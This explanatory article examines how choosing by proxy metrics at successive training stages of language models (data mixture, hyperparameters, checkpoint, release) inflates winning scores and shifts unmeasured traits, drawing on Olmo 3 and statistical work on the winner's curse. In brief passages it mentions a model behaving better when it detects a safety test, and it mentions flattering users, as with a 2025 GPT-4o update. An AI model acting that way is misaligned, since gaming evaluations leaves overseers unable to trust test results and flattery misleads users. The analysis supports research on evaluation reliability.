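# How selection compounds when successive training choices are each made by a metric

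## The automated choices in a training pipeline

At several points in a training pipeline, developers of large language models prepare a set of alternatives, score each one automatically and keep the one with the best score. Each of these points is a *choice*, and the alternatives are its *candidates*. Most pipelines have at least four choices: the data mixture (the proportions of sources such as web text, code and mathematics in the training data), the hyperparameters (settings that are not learned during training, such as the learning rate), the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and the release.

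Developers want a model that helps its users, but the score they use is usually a measurable stand-in, or *proxy metric*, such as the share of exam questions the model answers correctly. A small flaw in one proxy metric may do little damage. The combined effect of flaws across four successive choices is harder to judge, because each choice starts from what the previous one selected, and the flaws may add up or cancel depending on where they come from.

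### How a language model comes about

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or a fragment of one. Its behavior depends on its *parameters*, numerical weights that training adjusts a little at a time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes every stage of training for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Pretraining uses nearly six trillion tokens of mostly web text. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and after that on long documents. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It first trains the model to imitate worked answers, then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewards answers that pass a check.

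Few other pipelines can be inspected this way. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) notes that makers of proprietary models routinely keep even the parameter count secret. Commercial developers probably make the same four choices, but their metrics may differ and they can afford to choose among more candidates.

### The data mixture

Training text falls into *domains*, such as web pages about politics, Python code or academic papers. The Olmo team had a pool of about nine trillion tokens and trained on about six, so it had to decide how much of each domain to take and what to repeat. Each candidate mix is a list of proportions, one per domain, that add up to 1. With 24 web topics, there are far too many possible mixes to test each one with a full-size training run.

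*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that the institute used for Olmo 3. The team first trained a *swarm* of many small models, each on a different random mixture. Each model had 30 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the larger Olmo 3, and was trained on three billion tokens. The team drew the mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, centered on the natural mixture, in which each domain's share is proportional to its size. Its rule of thumb was five models per domain, but Chen and colleagues found that somewhat fewer are enough. With *m* domains, a swarm of 3(*m* + 1) models, or 75 models for 24 domains, led to a mixture about as good as the best they could find.

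Models this small do little better than chance on most exam questions, so accuracy would barely distinguish them. The team scored them in *bits per byte*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better, and a model's score can improve long before it starts to get answers right.

Next comes a regression. For each test task *i*, a formula predicts the score from the mixture:

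predicted score = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

Here p is the list of proportions, cᵢ is a constant, and Aᵢ holds one weight per domain. The fitting procedure sets cᵢ and Aᵢ from the swarm's results. Once the formulas are fitted, predicting the score of a new mixture takes almost no compute.

In the last step, a solver looks for the mixture with the lowest predicted score, averaged over the tasks, subject to a limit on repetition. If the full run needs *R* tokens and domain *j* holds *Nⱼ*, the domain's share may not exceed *kNⱼ/R*, where *k* is the number of times a text may appear. Without this limit, the chosen mixture would need more good text than there is. A mixture with 40 percent code, when code makes up 5 percent of the available data, would go through the code eight times. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) gives a toy version of the whole procedure.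 Three small models score 1.20, 1.13 and 1.48. The regression then predicts 1.44 for one untried mixture and 1.04 for another, and the solver picks the second, although nobody has trained a model on it.

The number of candidates is hard to state because the team would train about 120 models for 24 topics, while the solver compares a continuum of mixtures. Each formula has only 25 adjustable numbers, so there is less room for a mixture to look good by chance than "a continuum" suggests. But Chen and colleagues also chose the method itself by score, a layer of selection that is easy to leave out of the count. They compared six options for the prediction step and four for the solver, among other things, by training one-billion-parameter models on the resulting mixtures and scoring them on 52 tasks.

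The method worked by its own measure. *Olmo 3* reports that it improved one-billion-parameter models by an average of 0.056 bits per byte over the natural mixture of web topics. Scores got worse on 13 of 54 tasks, by at most 0.035.

#### Where the mixture metric and the goal part ways

The method assumes that a mixture that does relatively well for a small model should also do relatively well for a large one. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) spells out this assumption for RegMix, an earlier method of the same type that used 512 small models for 17 domains. Chen and colleagues tested it by training small and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and comparing the two rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was about 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters and 0.73 for models with one million. RegMix nominally used the smaller size, but after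 examining its public code, Chen and colleagues put the real figure nearer 15 million, a size that did well in their own test.

A correlation of 0.90 is good, but it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. It includes poor mixtures, which are easy to rank, while the solver has to find the best of the good ones. Results at one billion parameters also may not hold at 32 billion. König and colleagues make the general point that experiments on small models cannot establish by themselves that their results hold at scale. Checking this requires training larger models.

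In the solver comparison, a version with a penalty for straying from the natural mixture produced a better one-billion-parameter model than the solver that reached the lowest, and therefore best, predicted score. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise in the regression and in the step from small models to larger ones. Past a certain point, then, optimizing the prediction further meant fitting its errors.

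A small model's size also limits which skills it can be used to measure. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) argues that very small models become inaccurate guides when the mixture must also serve mathematics and code, because they have had too little training to show much ability on such tasks. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, warns that a mixture tuned to a small model may contain too much text of easy and medium difficulty and too little of the complex reasoning that the small model cannot handle.

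The mixture also depends on which tasks are in the test suite. When the Olmo team swapped in a suite heavy on mathematics, code or general questions, the method returned a mixture that favored that skill. Such trade-offs can be large. In the phase after pretraining, a mixture devoted to mathematics, code and reasoning scored 60.8 on the mathematics tests, against 57.3 for the final mixture, but 69.6 against 77.4 on multiple-choice questions outside science. Which mixture is better depends on which skills matter more, and the solver optimizes for the judgment about that built into the test suite.

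### Hyperparameters and checkpoints

When developers choose hyperparameters, the candidates are training runs with different settings, and the usual metric is validation loss (the prediction error on text kept out of training) or an average over benchmarks. There may be only a few candidates, because large runs take too much compute for developers to try hundreds. To train the Olmo 3 reasoning model to imitate worked answers, the team ran four learning rates side by side, each on 256 graphics processors for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging the results. For pretraining, developers often extrapolate from small runs and run into the same difficulty as with mixtures.

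The two choices also depend on each other. König and colleagues cite several studies in which the rules for scaling up a model held only while the composition of the data stayed the same, and another in which small models stopped being valid guides to data selection once other training settings changed. A team that picks the mixture first and the learning rate second has found the best learning rate for that mixture, but may have missed a better combination of the two.

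Checkpoints take less compute to compare, because a single run yields many of them. In its developer guidance on training pipelines, Google recommends training for a fixed number of steps, keeping the best few checkpoints by validation score and choosing among them at the end. It notes that the best checkpoint is often not the last, particularly when performance fluctuates around some value instead of climbing. In that case, though, the checkpoint with the best score may just be the one evaluated at the top of a fluctuation.

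In practice, developers choose hyperparameters and checkpoints together. The Olmo team used its benchmark suite to find the most promising checkpoints from the four learning rates, asked each one informal "vibe-test" questions, and settled on a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. Because checkpoints can be averaged, four runs provide many more than four candidates.

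A benchmark average can also hide opposite changes in the scores it combines. After the first release, the team extended the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300. Its score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges answers to ordinary requests. The later checkpoint would score higher on most averages, but a developer who cared mainly about conversation might well keep the earlier one.

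### Release

At release, the choice is often between just two candidates, the new model and the one already in service. Developers compare them partly on offline benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions they run on their own machines. Safety tests measure, for example, how often a model helps with a harmful request. If the product has live users, the company also runs *A/B tests*, in which a random share of users gets the new model while the rest keep the old one, and compares how the two groups behave or rate the answers.

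Each of these can go wrong differently. By the time of release, developers have often used the same benchmarks to guide their choices for months. Safety tests cover only the harms someone thought to write down. Measurement on live users is generally the most realistic, as Google says, because it matches how people use the model. But users may reward pleasing responses over helpful ones, as OpenAI found in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o.

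To guard against the first problem, the Olmo team set aside four benchmarks, one for each broad skill it was targeting, and did not run them on Olmo 3 until after the release. Examples that have played no part in any choice form a *holdout*, and scores on them are free of the bias that months of steering introduce. Keeping a holdout separate is harder than it sounds. For long documents, the team developed on one suite and held back another, but noted that the two partly overlap.

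### Goodhart's law

The general worry behind these cases is known as Goodhart's law, and its familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

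*Regressional* Goodhart can occur whenever the metric and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Choosing basketball players by height alone produces a tall team, some of whom play badly. Similarly, choosing the learning rate with the lowest validation loss partly selects for a lucky run. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, since a Bayesian can discount the score in advance. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a candidate outside the range where the metric and the goal were correlated. For example, a solver that puts most of the training data into one web topic relies on the regression's prediction for a mixture unlike any in the swarm.

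In *causal* Goodhart, the metric and the goal share a cause, but raising the metric does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example with a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to favor length, and the checkpoint it scores highest may just write longer answers. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone or something games the metric, such as a model that behaves better when it can tell it is in a safety test. The same paper left this variant out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were not capable enough, and warned that its results might not hold for later models that were.

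The harm from selecting by a metric depends partly on how the metric's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the metric is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from candidates that the metric badly misjudges. A pipeline that compares more candidates is more likely to encounter these large discrepancies.

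### Chance error and systematic error

For someone who has to run a pipeline, a cruder division is often more useful than the four variants, because it decides what to do next. The score of a candidate has three parts:

score = wanted quality + systematic error + chance error

*Chance error* is the part of a metric's error that would change with other evaluation examples or another training run. If a model answers 70 percent of all possible questions of some type correctly, its score on a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.45 percentage points. Using 4,000 questions halves that error. *Systematic error* stays however much data the developers use. If long answers score higher than they should on these questions, they will still do so on a sample of a million.

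Benchmark scores vary by chance for several reasons, and adding questions reduces only one source of that variation. The Olmo team repeated its post-training evaluations three times on each of 14 models. The typical standard deviation was 0.22 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, so a one-point lead is meaningful on MMLU but means very little on GPQA. Training also adds noise. Two runs of the 32-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed averaged 66.8 and 65.4 on the mathematics tests. Averaging out such differences requires more training runs, which cost far more than additional questions. Heineman offers a cheaper way to gauge this noise. In tests with ten one-billion-parameter models, the noise between seeds correlated with the noise between neighboring checkpoints of a single run, which any team can measure without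 additional training runs.

Such repetitions do not reveal systematic error. The Olmo team found that Flan, a public collection of instruction data, contained benchmark questions, and that the leaks often included complete validation or test sets. A metric built on those benchmarks may, in every repetition, favor mixtures that contain a lot of Flan. When the team removed the leaked material, scores fell substantially on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP. But on the mathematics test GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model trained on the cleaned data did better, so even when a flaw is known, the direction of its effect has to be measured.

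König and colleagues offer a finer vocabulary of four types of validity, borrowed from the social sciences. *Statistical validity* concerns chance error, or whether an estimate from a finite, noisy sample reflects the true value. The other three types concern systematic error. *Internal validity* concerns whether the developers' change caused the difference in scores, *external validity* whether a result from one setting, such as a small model, holds in another, and *construct validity* whether the measurement captures what the question was about. Using small models mainly threatens external validity, and using substitute outcomes mainly threatens construct validity. The Olmo mixture choice relies on both a small model and a substitute outcome, bits per byte.

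A systematic error that is the same for every candidate does not affect which one is chosen, because it shifts all the scores equally without changing their order. If a test overstates every score by two points, the same candidate still ranks first. The errors to look for are those that favor some candidates over others.

### A running example

The effect can be estimated with a simple imaginary pipeline that chooses the mixture, hyperparameters, checkpoint and release, in that order. At each step, it scores 16 candidates on 1,000 evaluation questions and keeps the one with the highest score. The candidates answer about 70 percent of the questions correctly, so each score has the standard error of 1.45 points calculated above. The results depend on whether the four choices share one set of questions or each use a fresh set, so the example covers both cases.

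Sixteen candidates per choice is a compromise between the four learning rates of Olmo 3 and the far larger number of models in a swarm, though it is certainly too many for most releases. The pipeline scores 64 candidates in all and ends with one of 65,536 possible combinations. Even if all 16 candidates at some choice were equally good, one would still score highest, most likely above its true value (the winner's curse), and the pipeline would record an improvement.

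### Taking inventory

Running such calculations on a real pipeline requires knowing what the choices were. Google advises developers to track experiments in a spreadsheet that includes the number of trials in each study and the validation performance of its best checkpoint. The winner had to beat every discarded candidate, whether or not anyone recorded it, so Google's remark that "Untracked experiments might as well not exist" does not hold for selection.

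Two further columns are worth adding. The first names the exact benchmark and split used for evaluation, because metrics with different names can rest on the same questions. In Olmo 3, for example, the suite that scores the small models in bits per byte draws its tasks from the suite that ranks the later mixtures by accuracy. Google's guidance describes overfitting to a validation set through repeated use as "rarely a practical concern", but it covers only a single study, and only this column shows how many choices have used the same set. The second column lists who or what sees the result. A solver uses a score once, in a fixed way, while people who see it also use what they learned to design new candidates and make the next choice.

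The table is filled in for Olmo 3. Adapting it to another pipeline means replacing the entries and adding a row for each additional choice.

| Choice | Metric | Number of candidates | Evaluation data | Who or what sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture, pretraining | Predicted bits per byte, averaged over tasks | About 5 small models per domain, then a continuous search | Suite for small models, with tasks from the main benchmark suite | Regression and solver; the data team, over three rounds |
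| Data mixture, second phase | Benchmark averages, before and after a short post-training | 5 full mixtures; over 80 small trials for mathematics data alone | Main benchmark suite; post-training suite | The data team, after every round |
| Hyperparameters (learning rate, first post-training stage) | Scores on the benchmark suite | 4 | Post-training suite | The post-training team |
| Checkpoint (same stage) | Scores on the benchmark suite, then informal questions | The best few from the 4 runs, and averages of them | Post-training suite; the team's own questions | The post-training team |
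| Release | Benchmark and safety scores | The final model of each size and type | Both suites; four held-out benchmarks, after release only | The developers; after release, the public |

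## How far a winning score overstates the model

Even if the metric has no systematic error, the winning score is too high on average. The highest score is never below the score of the truly best candidate, whose score is right on average, so the expected highest score is at least the best true value. It is higher than that whenever another candidate can win by luck. When one does, the developer also gets a model worse than the best one available, so the winning score overstates that model by even more.

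*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where an analyst ranks alternatives by estimated value. The more common name, winner's curse, comes from oil companies that overpaid for drilling leases at auction. Smith and Winkler's example has three alternatives, each estimated with a standard error of 1. If all three are worth the same, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The average error falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard error apart, and to 0.21 if they are two standard errors apart.

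The 2006 paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 for those last two cases. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes these incorrect figures to an error in the simulation. A direct calculation gives the same two figures for the gap between the winning estimate and the *best* true value. If the old figures measure that gap, they leave out the value lost by picking the wrong alternative, which happens 27 percent of the time when the values are one standard error apart.

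### The size of the overstatement

If all N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, then on average

overstatement = c(N) × σ

where σ is the standard error of one score and c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives c(N) and applies it to the running example, where σ is 1.45 points.

| Candidates (N) | c(N) | Overstatement in points, independent errors | Overstatement in points, candidates differ on 10% of questions |
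|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.4 | 1.66 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 4.1 | 2.00 |

With 16 candidates and independent errors, the winner would score about 72.6 percent, although it is no better than the other 15. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Doubling it would take more than 2,000 candidates, while using four times as many questions would halve it.

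Independence is a poor assumption here, because the candidates answer the same questions and usually share most of their training. A question that one of them gets wrong is likely to defeat the others too. What matters is how often two candidates differ in correctness, meaning that exactly one of them gets a question right. If that happens on a share *d* of *n* questions and the two are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n). Each candidate contributes half of the variance, so the part of the error that belongs to one candidate alone has a standard deviation of √(d/2n). The rest of the error moves all scores up or down together and has no influence on which one wins. This gives

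overstatement = c(N) × √(d/2n)

If any two candidates differ on 10 percent of the 1,000 questions, each candidate's own error is 0.71 points and the overstatement is 1.77 × 0.71, or about 1.25 points. Independent candidates at 70 percent accuracy would differ on 42 percent of the questions (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), which gives the same overstatement as before, 2.6 points.

A team that stores its results question by question can compute *d* directly, averaging over pairs of candidates. The value of *d* will vary from choice to choice. If neighboring checkpoints of one run differed on only 2 percent of the questions, picking the best of 16 would overstate the winner's score by 0.56 points. Models trained on very different mixtures would probably differ on more questions, which would make the overstatement larger.

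### How much of the gain is real

Equally good candidates are the worst case, because all of the apparent gain is then luck. Suppose instead that the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Scores then vary because of both these real differences and each candidate's own chance error of 0.71 points, so their standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.71²), or 0.87 points. The winner of 16 therefore scores about 1.5 points above the average candidate. Real differences account for a third of the variance in scores (0.25 of 0.75), so about 0.5 points of the gain are real and one point is luck.

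A developer who knew the candidates' true scores would gain 0.9 points by picking the best one. Picking by measured scores on 1,000 questions yields a real gain of 0.5 points, so noise removes almost half of the possible gain. With 4,000 questions, the real gain rises to 0.7 points, while the apparent gain falls from 1.5 to 1.1. A team that judged evaluation sets by the size of the apparent gain would therefore choose the 1,000-question set, even though it produces the smaller real gain.

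More candidates still help in this model. With 256 candidates, the apparent gain is 2.4 points and the real gain is 0.8. Chance error inflates the winning score, but it does not make choosing by score worse on average than choosing at random.

Whether a difference counts as real also depends on what the developer keeps. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) trained three kinds of image model on three data sets, 50 times each, changing only the sources of randomness. The standard deviation of final accuracy across runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points, so a spread of 0.5 points among 16 candidates could come entirely from luck in training. A developer who keeps the winning checkpoint also keeps that half point, because the luck is in the model's parameters, but the whole 1.5 points can vanish if the developer keeps only the winning learning rate and trains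 a new model with it.

### Shrinkage

The same arithmetic gives a correction. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and *τ* the standard deviation of each candidate's own chance error. Then

corrected value = average score + w × (score − average score), with w = s² / (s² + τ²)

In the running example *w* is one third, so a winner at 71.5 percent in a field that averages 70 gets a corrected value of 70.5. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*, and Smith and Winkler proposed it as a Bayesian remedy. If *s* and *τ* are right and the errors are normal, the winner's corrected value is correct on average, even after selection.

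When every candidate has the same *w*, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. It can change the decision when some candidates answered fewer questions than others, or when the winner has to beat an option that wasn't among the candidates. Suppose the team knows from long use that its existing default is 0.8 points better than the average candidate. The winner's raw score is 1.5 points above average, which beats the default, but its corrected gain is only 0.5 points, which doesn't.

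A team doesn't know *s*, but can estimate it by taking the variance of the observed scores and subtracting the part due to chance, here 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. With only 16 scores, the variance has a standard error of about 0.27, so the estimate of 0.25 could easily have come out at zero or at twice its value. Pooling ten earlier comparisons of the same kind would reduce the standard error to about 0.09, which is a good reason to keep the scores of losing candidates. A team that assumed a true spread of 1 point instead of 0.5 would credit the winner with a gain of 1.0 point, double the right figure.

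*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a family of methods that can estimate the spread and the individual values together. Researchers are still working to make such corrections less sensitive to their assumptions. Mudd and colleagues report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that their correction removed more bias than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its modeling assumptions were substantially wrong.

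### Nested cross-validation

The alternative is to measure the winner on a holdout. Nested cross-validation repeats this with a different split each time, so that it uses every example both to choose a model and to check one.

Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and rotates until each part has served as the test. If a developer picks the candidate with the best average score, that average is inflated like any other winning score. Nested cross-validation adds an outer loop. The developer sets one part aside, runs the entire selection on the remaining data, including the inner cross-validation, and scores the winner on the part set aside. The developer repeats this for each part and averages the scores. Because the outer rounds may pick different winners, the final average estimates how well models chosen by this procedure perform,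 not how well one particular model does.

With five outer parts, five inner parts and 16 candidates, nested cross-validation takes 400 training runs before any final retraining, which is too many for large language models. But if the candidates are already trained, only the questions need splitting. The team picks the winner on 800 questions, scores it on the other 200, and does this five times. This slightly underestimates the gain, because choosing on 800 questions yields a real gain of 0.47 points in the running example, against 0.51 with all 1,000. The estimate also has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, which is larger than the gain itself. Shrinkage gives a steadier estimate if the assumed spread is about right, while nested cross-validation doesn't need that assumption, so it makes sense to use both and investigate if they disagree badly.

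### Measurements on small data

Much of the later experimental work builds on Cawley and Talbot's 2010 paper, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 64 points each from a known distribution, so they could calculate any model's true error. On each data set, they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters step by step to lower its cross-validation error. The average true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose again, while the cross-validation error kept falling.

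They then compared two versions of the classifier on thirteen benchmark data sets. The simple version had one scale setting for all input features, and the flexible version had one for each. The simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version did on only one, even though the simple version is a special case of the flexible one and so can never be better if the flexible version's settings are ideal. On a heart data set with 170 training examples, the flexible version had the better selection score but misclassified 22.8 percent of the test examples, against 16.7 percent for the simple version.

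In the calculation with 16 candidates, adding candidates cannot cause this kind of loss, because they all come from the same distribution and each is as likely to be good as any other. In Cawley and Talbot's experiments, prolonged tuning led to settings that fitted the quirks of a small sample and were worse on average. A pipeline that searches over many hyperparameters with little evaluation data risks the same loss.

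Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, asked how often tuning does this kind of damage, which they distinguish from overstatement. A winner's validation score can be far too high even when the winner is the best choice available, in which case only the reported score is wrong. *Overtuning* means that an earlier leader in the same search was truly better than the final one. They measure its relative size by dividing the true performance lost since the best leader by the largest true improvement any leader made over the starting configuration. A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value above 1 means it ended with a configuration worse than the one it started with.

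Schneider and colleagues computed this for seven published collections of tuning runs. They left out the 38.5 percent of runs in which tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001, because the ratio becomes unstable there. Of the remaining runs, about 60 percent had no overtuning, 70 percent had a relative value below 0.1, and about 10 percent had severe overtuning, with a relative value above 1. The results varied widely between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in over half of their runs and had severe overtuning in more than 15 percent.

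In a closer analysis of 14,400 of these searches, each with 500 configurations, using data sets of 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by almost half, and using repeated cross-validation instead of a single validation split cut them by almost 40 percent. Longer searches raised the odds, but by less and less as they went on. Log loss, which is related to the bits per byte used to choose the Olmo mixture, made overtuning slightly more frequent than accuracy did, but less than half as large when it occurred. Most models in these collections are small and built for tabular data, so the 10 percent figure is weak evidence about language models, but the benefits of more data and steadier estimates should carry over.

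### Tuning on the test set

In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert published the largest direct measurement of the overstatement in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They studied how much harm it does to choose hyperparameters on the same data used for the reported score. They used two sets of small classification problems with images or signals and three language tasks, with eight model architectures for each. For each run, they split the data afresh into training, validation and test sets and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters. They then compared the test scores of the model that did best on the validation set and the model that did best on the test set. With 30 runs per architecture, they trained 36,000 models in total.

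The validation and test sets were random halves of the same leftover data, so the winners on each should be equally good on average. The gap between them on the test set therefore directly estimates the overstatement. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the gap averaged 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the architecture. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, it was 0.99 to 1.58 points. Most of this difference is expected from the size of the evaluation sets, which had about 11,000 examples for CIFAR-10 and 750 for MRPC. As a check, Fregonara and colleagues scored the selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images, and the advantage of the test-set winners disappeared (86.12 percent against 86.16).

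The formula for independent, equally good candidates would give a gap of about 0.45 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC. The measured gaps are roughly a fifth to a third of that on CIFAR-10 and two fifths to just over half on MRPC. The running example assumes overlapping errors and real differences between candidates, and its gap is 40 percent of the independent figure, so its assumptions look reasonable. The gap was zero in 48 percent of the runs on CIFAR-10 and 13 percent on MRPC, nearly always because the same configuration had won on both sets.

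The effect was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and task. In 35 of them it was smaller than the standard deviation of the test score between runs, and Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly benign. That comparison is a little too reassuring, because variation between runs goes in both directions and averages out over repeated runs, while the overstatement always favors the winner and does not average out.

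Their better argument is about rankings. When they tuned all eight architectures on the test set, the order stayed the same on three of the five tasks, and on each of the other two, only one pair of nearly equal neighbors changed places. Cawley and Talbot had warned that biased evaluation favors whichever method overfits the selection score most, but the two findings are compatible. On MRPC, the architectures' accuracy ranged over five points while the overstatement varied by only 0.6, so it could reorder only models that were nearly tied. Candidates in a real pipeline often are. A ranking is also reliable only if every model in it has had the same amount of tuning. At release, for example, a new model that has just won a search may be compared with an old one that has not.

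The experiment leaves out systematic error by design. Both sets come from the same source and use the same measure of accuracy, so a metric that rewarded the wrong models would do so on both sets without widening the gap between the two scores. The experiment also covers one hyperparameter search at a time, with random candidates that do not depend on earlier results. Fregonara and colleagues list this as a limitation because inflation can build up when many people reuse a test set, and adding candidates to a single search does not reproduce that.

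## How selection adds up over several choices

When a pipeline makes four choices among 16 candidates, the combined selection can be much stronger than the selection from any one choice, or no stronger, depending on where the candidates come from.

In *successive changes*, each choice adds its own effect to the model. The team picks a mixture, trains 16 new models on it with different hyperparameters, picks one of those settings, and so on, so each choice compares candidates that did not exist before the previous one. In *successive filters*, the team makes all its candidates at the start and then narrows the pool, perhaps from 16 to 8 by validation loss, to 4 by a benchmark average, to 2 by a safety test and to 1 by an A/B test. Even if every filter favored the same property, the survivor would still be one of the original 16, so on average it could be at most as far above the pool's average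 as the best of 16, which is c(16), or 1.77 standard deviations. Four successive changes can add up to four times that.

### Sorting real choices

Choosing the mixture or the hyperparameters is normally a change, because the team trains something new after each decision. Choosing a checkpoint can be a change or a filter. If the settings are already fixed, a single run produces new differences between checkpoints, and picking one adds an effect. The Olmo 3 team instead compared checkpoints from four learning rates side by side, first on benchmarks and then with informal questions, which amounts to filtering one pool. Google's advice to keep the best few checkpoints and choose among them at the end also describes a filter.

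Release is a filter when developers only choose between the new model and the old one, since the choice changes neither. But if the new model fails a safety test and the developers train and test another, the pool of candidates grows to include every failed attempt. In the running example, the 16 candidates at release must be variants of the chosen checkpoint, such as those from 16 short final training runs with different settings. Otherwise release is a filter, and the example has only three changes.

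When one selection step is nested inside another, it is easy to undercount the candidates. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, analyze a common way to build an ensemble, a group of models that combine their predictions. The developer starts N training runs, scores each run at q checkpoints and keeps the best checkpoint of each, which takes N × q evaluations on the validation set. If the developer then keeps only the best of 16 runs with 16 checkpoints each, the winner is the best of 256 candidates, not 16. For equally good candidates with independent errors, this raises the overstatement in the winner's score from 1.77 to 2.83 standard errors. Neighboring checkpoints share much of their error, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two, but someone reading a spreadsheet with one row per run would arrive at the lower one.

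Pintelas and Livieris prove that the best validation loss is lower than the best true loss by at most s√(2 ln(Nq)) on average, where s is the scale of the chance error. For 256 evaluations, the limit is 3.33s. This limit is loose. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen ways to compute c(N), rates √(2 ln N) as hopelessly inaccurate for small samples. At N = 16, that formula gives 2.35 instead of 1.77. Because the result is an upper limit, it does not support the *GeNeX* paper's further statement that the optimism grows at least this fast.

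Building the ensemble adds more selection, because the developer adds one model at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the ensemble's validation loss the most. Choosing 4 members out of 16 this way means comparing 16 + 15 + 14 + 13 = 58 ensembles on the same data. Pintelas and Livieris argue that the bias compounds with the number of members, though they do not calculate by how much. As part of their remedy, they stop choosing checkpoints and train each network for a fixed one to three passes over the data without looking at validation scores, which removes q from the count. They study image classifiers, but the count does not depend on the kind of model.

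### The shift in a trait nobody measured

An *unmeasured trait* is a property of the model that the metric in use does not capture, such as how readily the model flatters its users. Selection can still change such a trait. Animal and plant breeders call this *correlated response*. For example, dairy cows bred for milk yield became less fertile, although breeders were not selecting for lower fertility.

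The breeders' calculation carries over directly. Suppose the score and the trait are both roughly normal among the candidates and have a correlation of ρ. A candidate whose score is z standard deviations above average then has, on average, a trait value that is ρ × z × σ above average, where σ is the trait's standard deviation among the candidates. For the best of N candidates, z is c(N) on average, so one choice moves the trait by c(N) × ρ × σ. If the effects of successive changes add, the pipeline moves it by

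total shift = sum over all choices of c(N) × ρ × σ

where each choice has its own N, ρ and σ.

If ρ is 0.3 in the running example and σ is the same at every choice, each choice moves the trait by 1.77 × 0.3, or 0.53σ, and four in the same direction move it by 2.1σ. If pipelines instead picked a candidate at random each time, the trait would vary between them with a standard deviation of 2σ, because four independent contributions have four times the variance of one. The selected pipeline is therefore about one standard deviation (1.06) above the average of the unselected ones. Roughly 71 percent of selected models would be above that average after one choice, and 86 percent after four.

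The drift becomes easier to see as choices accumulate, because it grows with the number of choices while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number. A team looking at 16 candidates would probably miss a correlation of 0.3, because an estimate of ρ from 16 points has a standard error of about 0.24.

Shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Suppose four choices each shift the trait by the same amount. If two push it up and two push it down, the expected total shift is zero. If three push it one way and one pushes it the other, the expected total is 1.06σ in the direction of the three. Whether the choices push in the same direction depends largely on whether their metrics share errors.

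Real choices vary more than this. The next table applies the formula to invented figures for average answer length, in words, when the team measures only accuracy.

| Choice | N | ρ | σ (words) | Shift (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mixture | 64 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Hyperparameters | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Checkpoint | 16 | 0.3 | 5 | 2.6 |
| Release variant | 2 | 0.6 | 15 | 5.1 |
| Total | | | | 11.1 |

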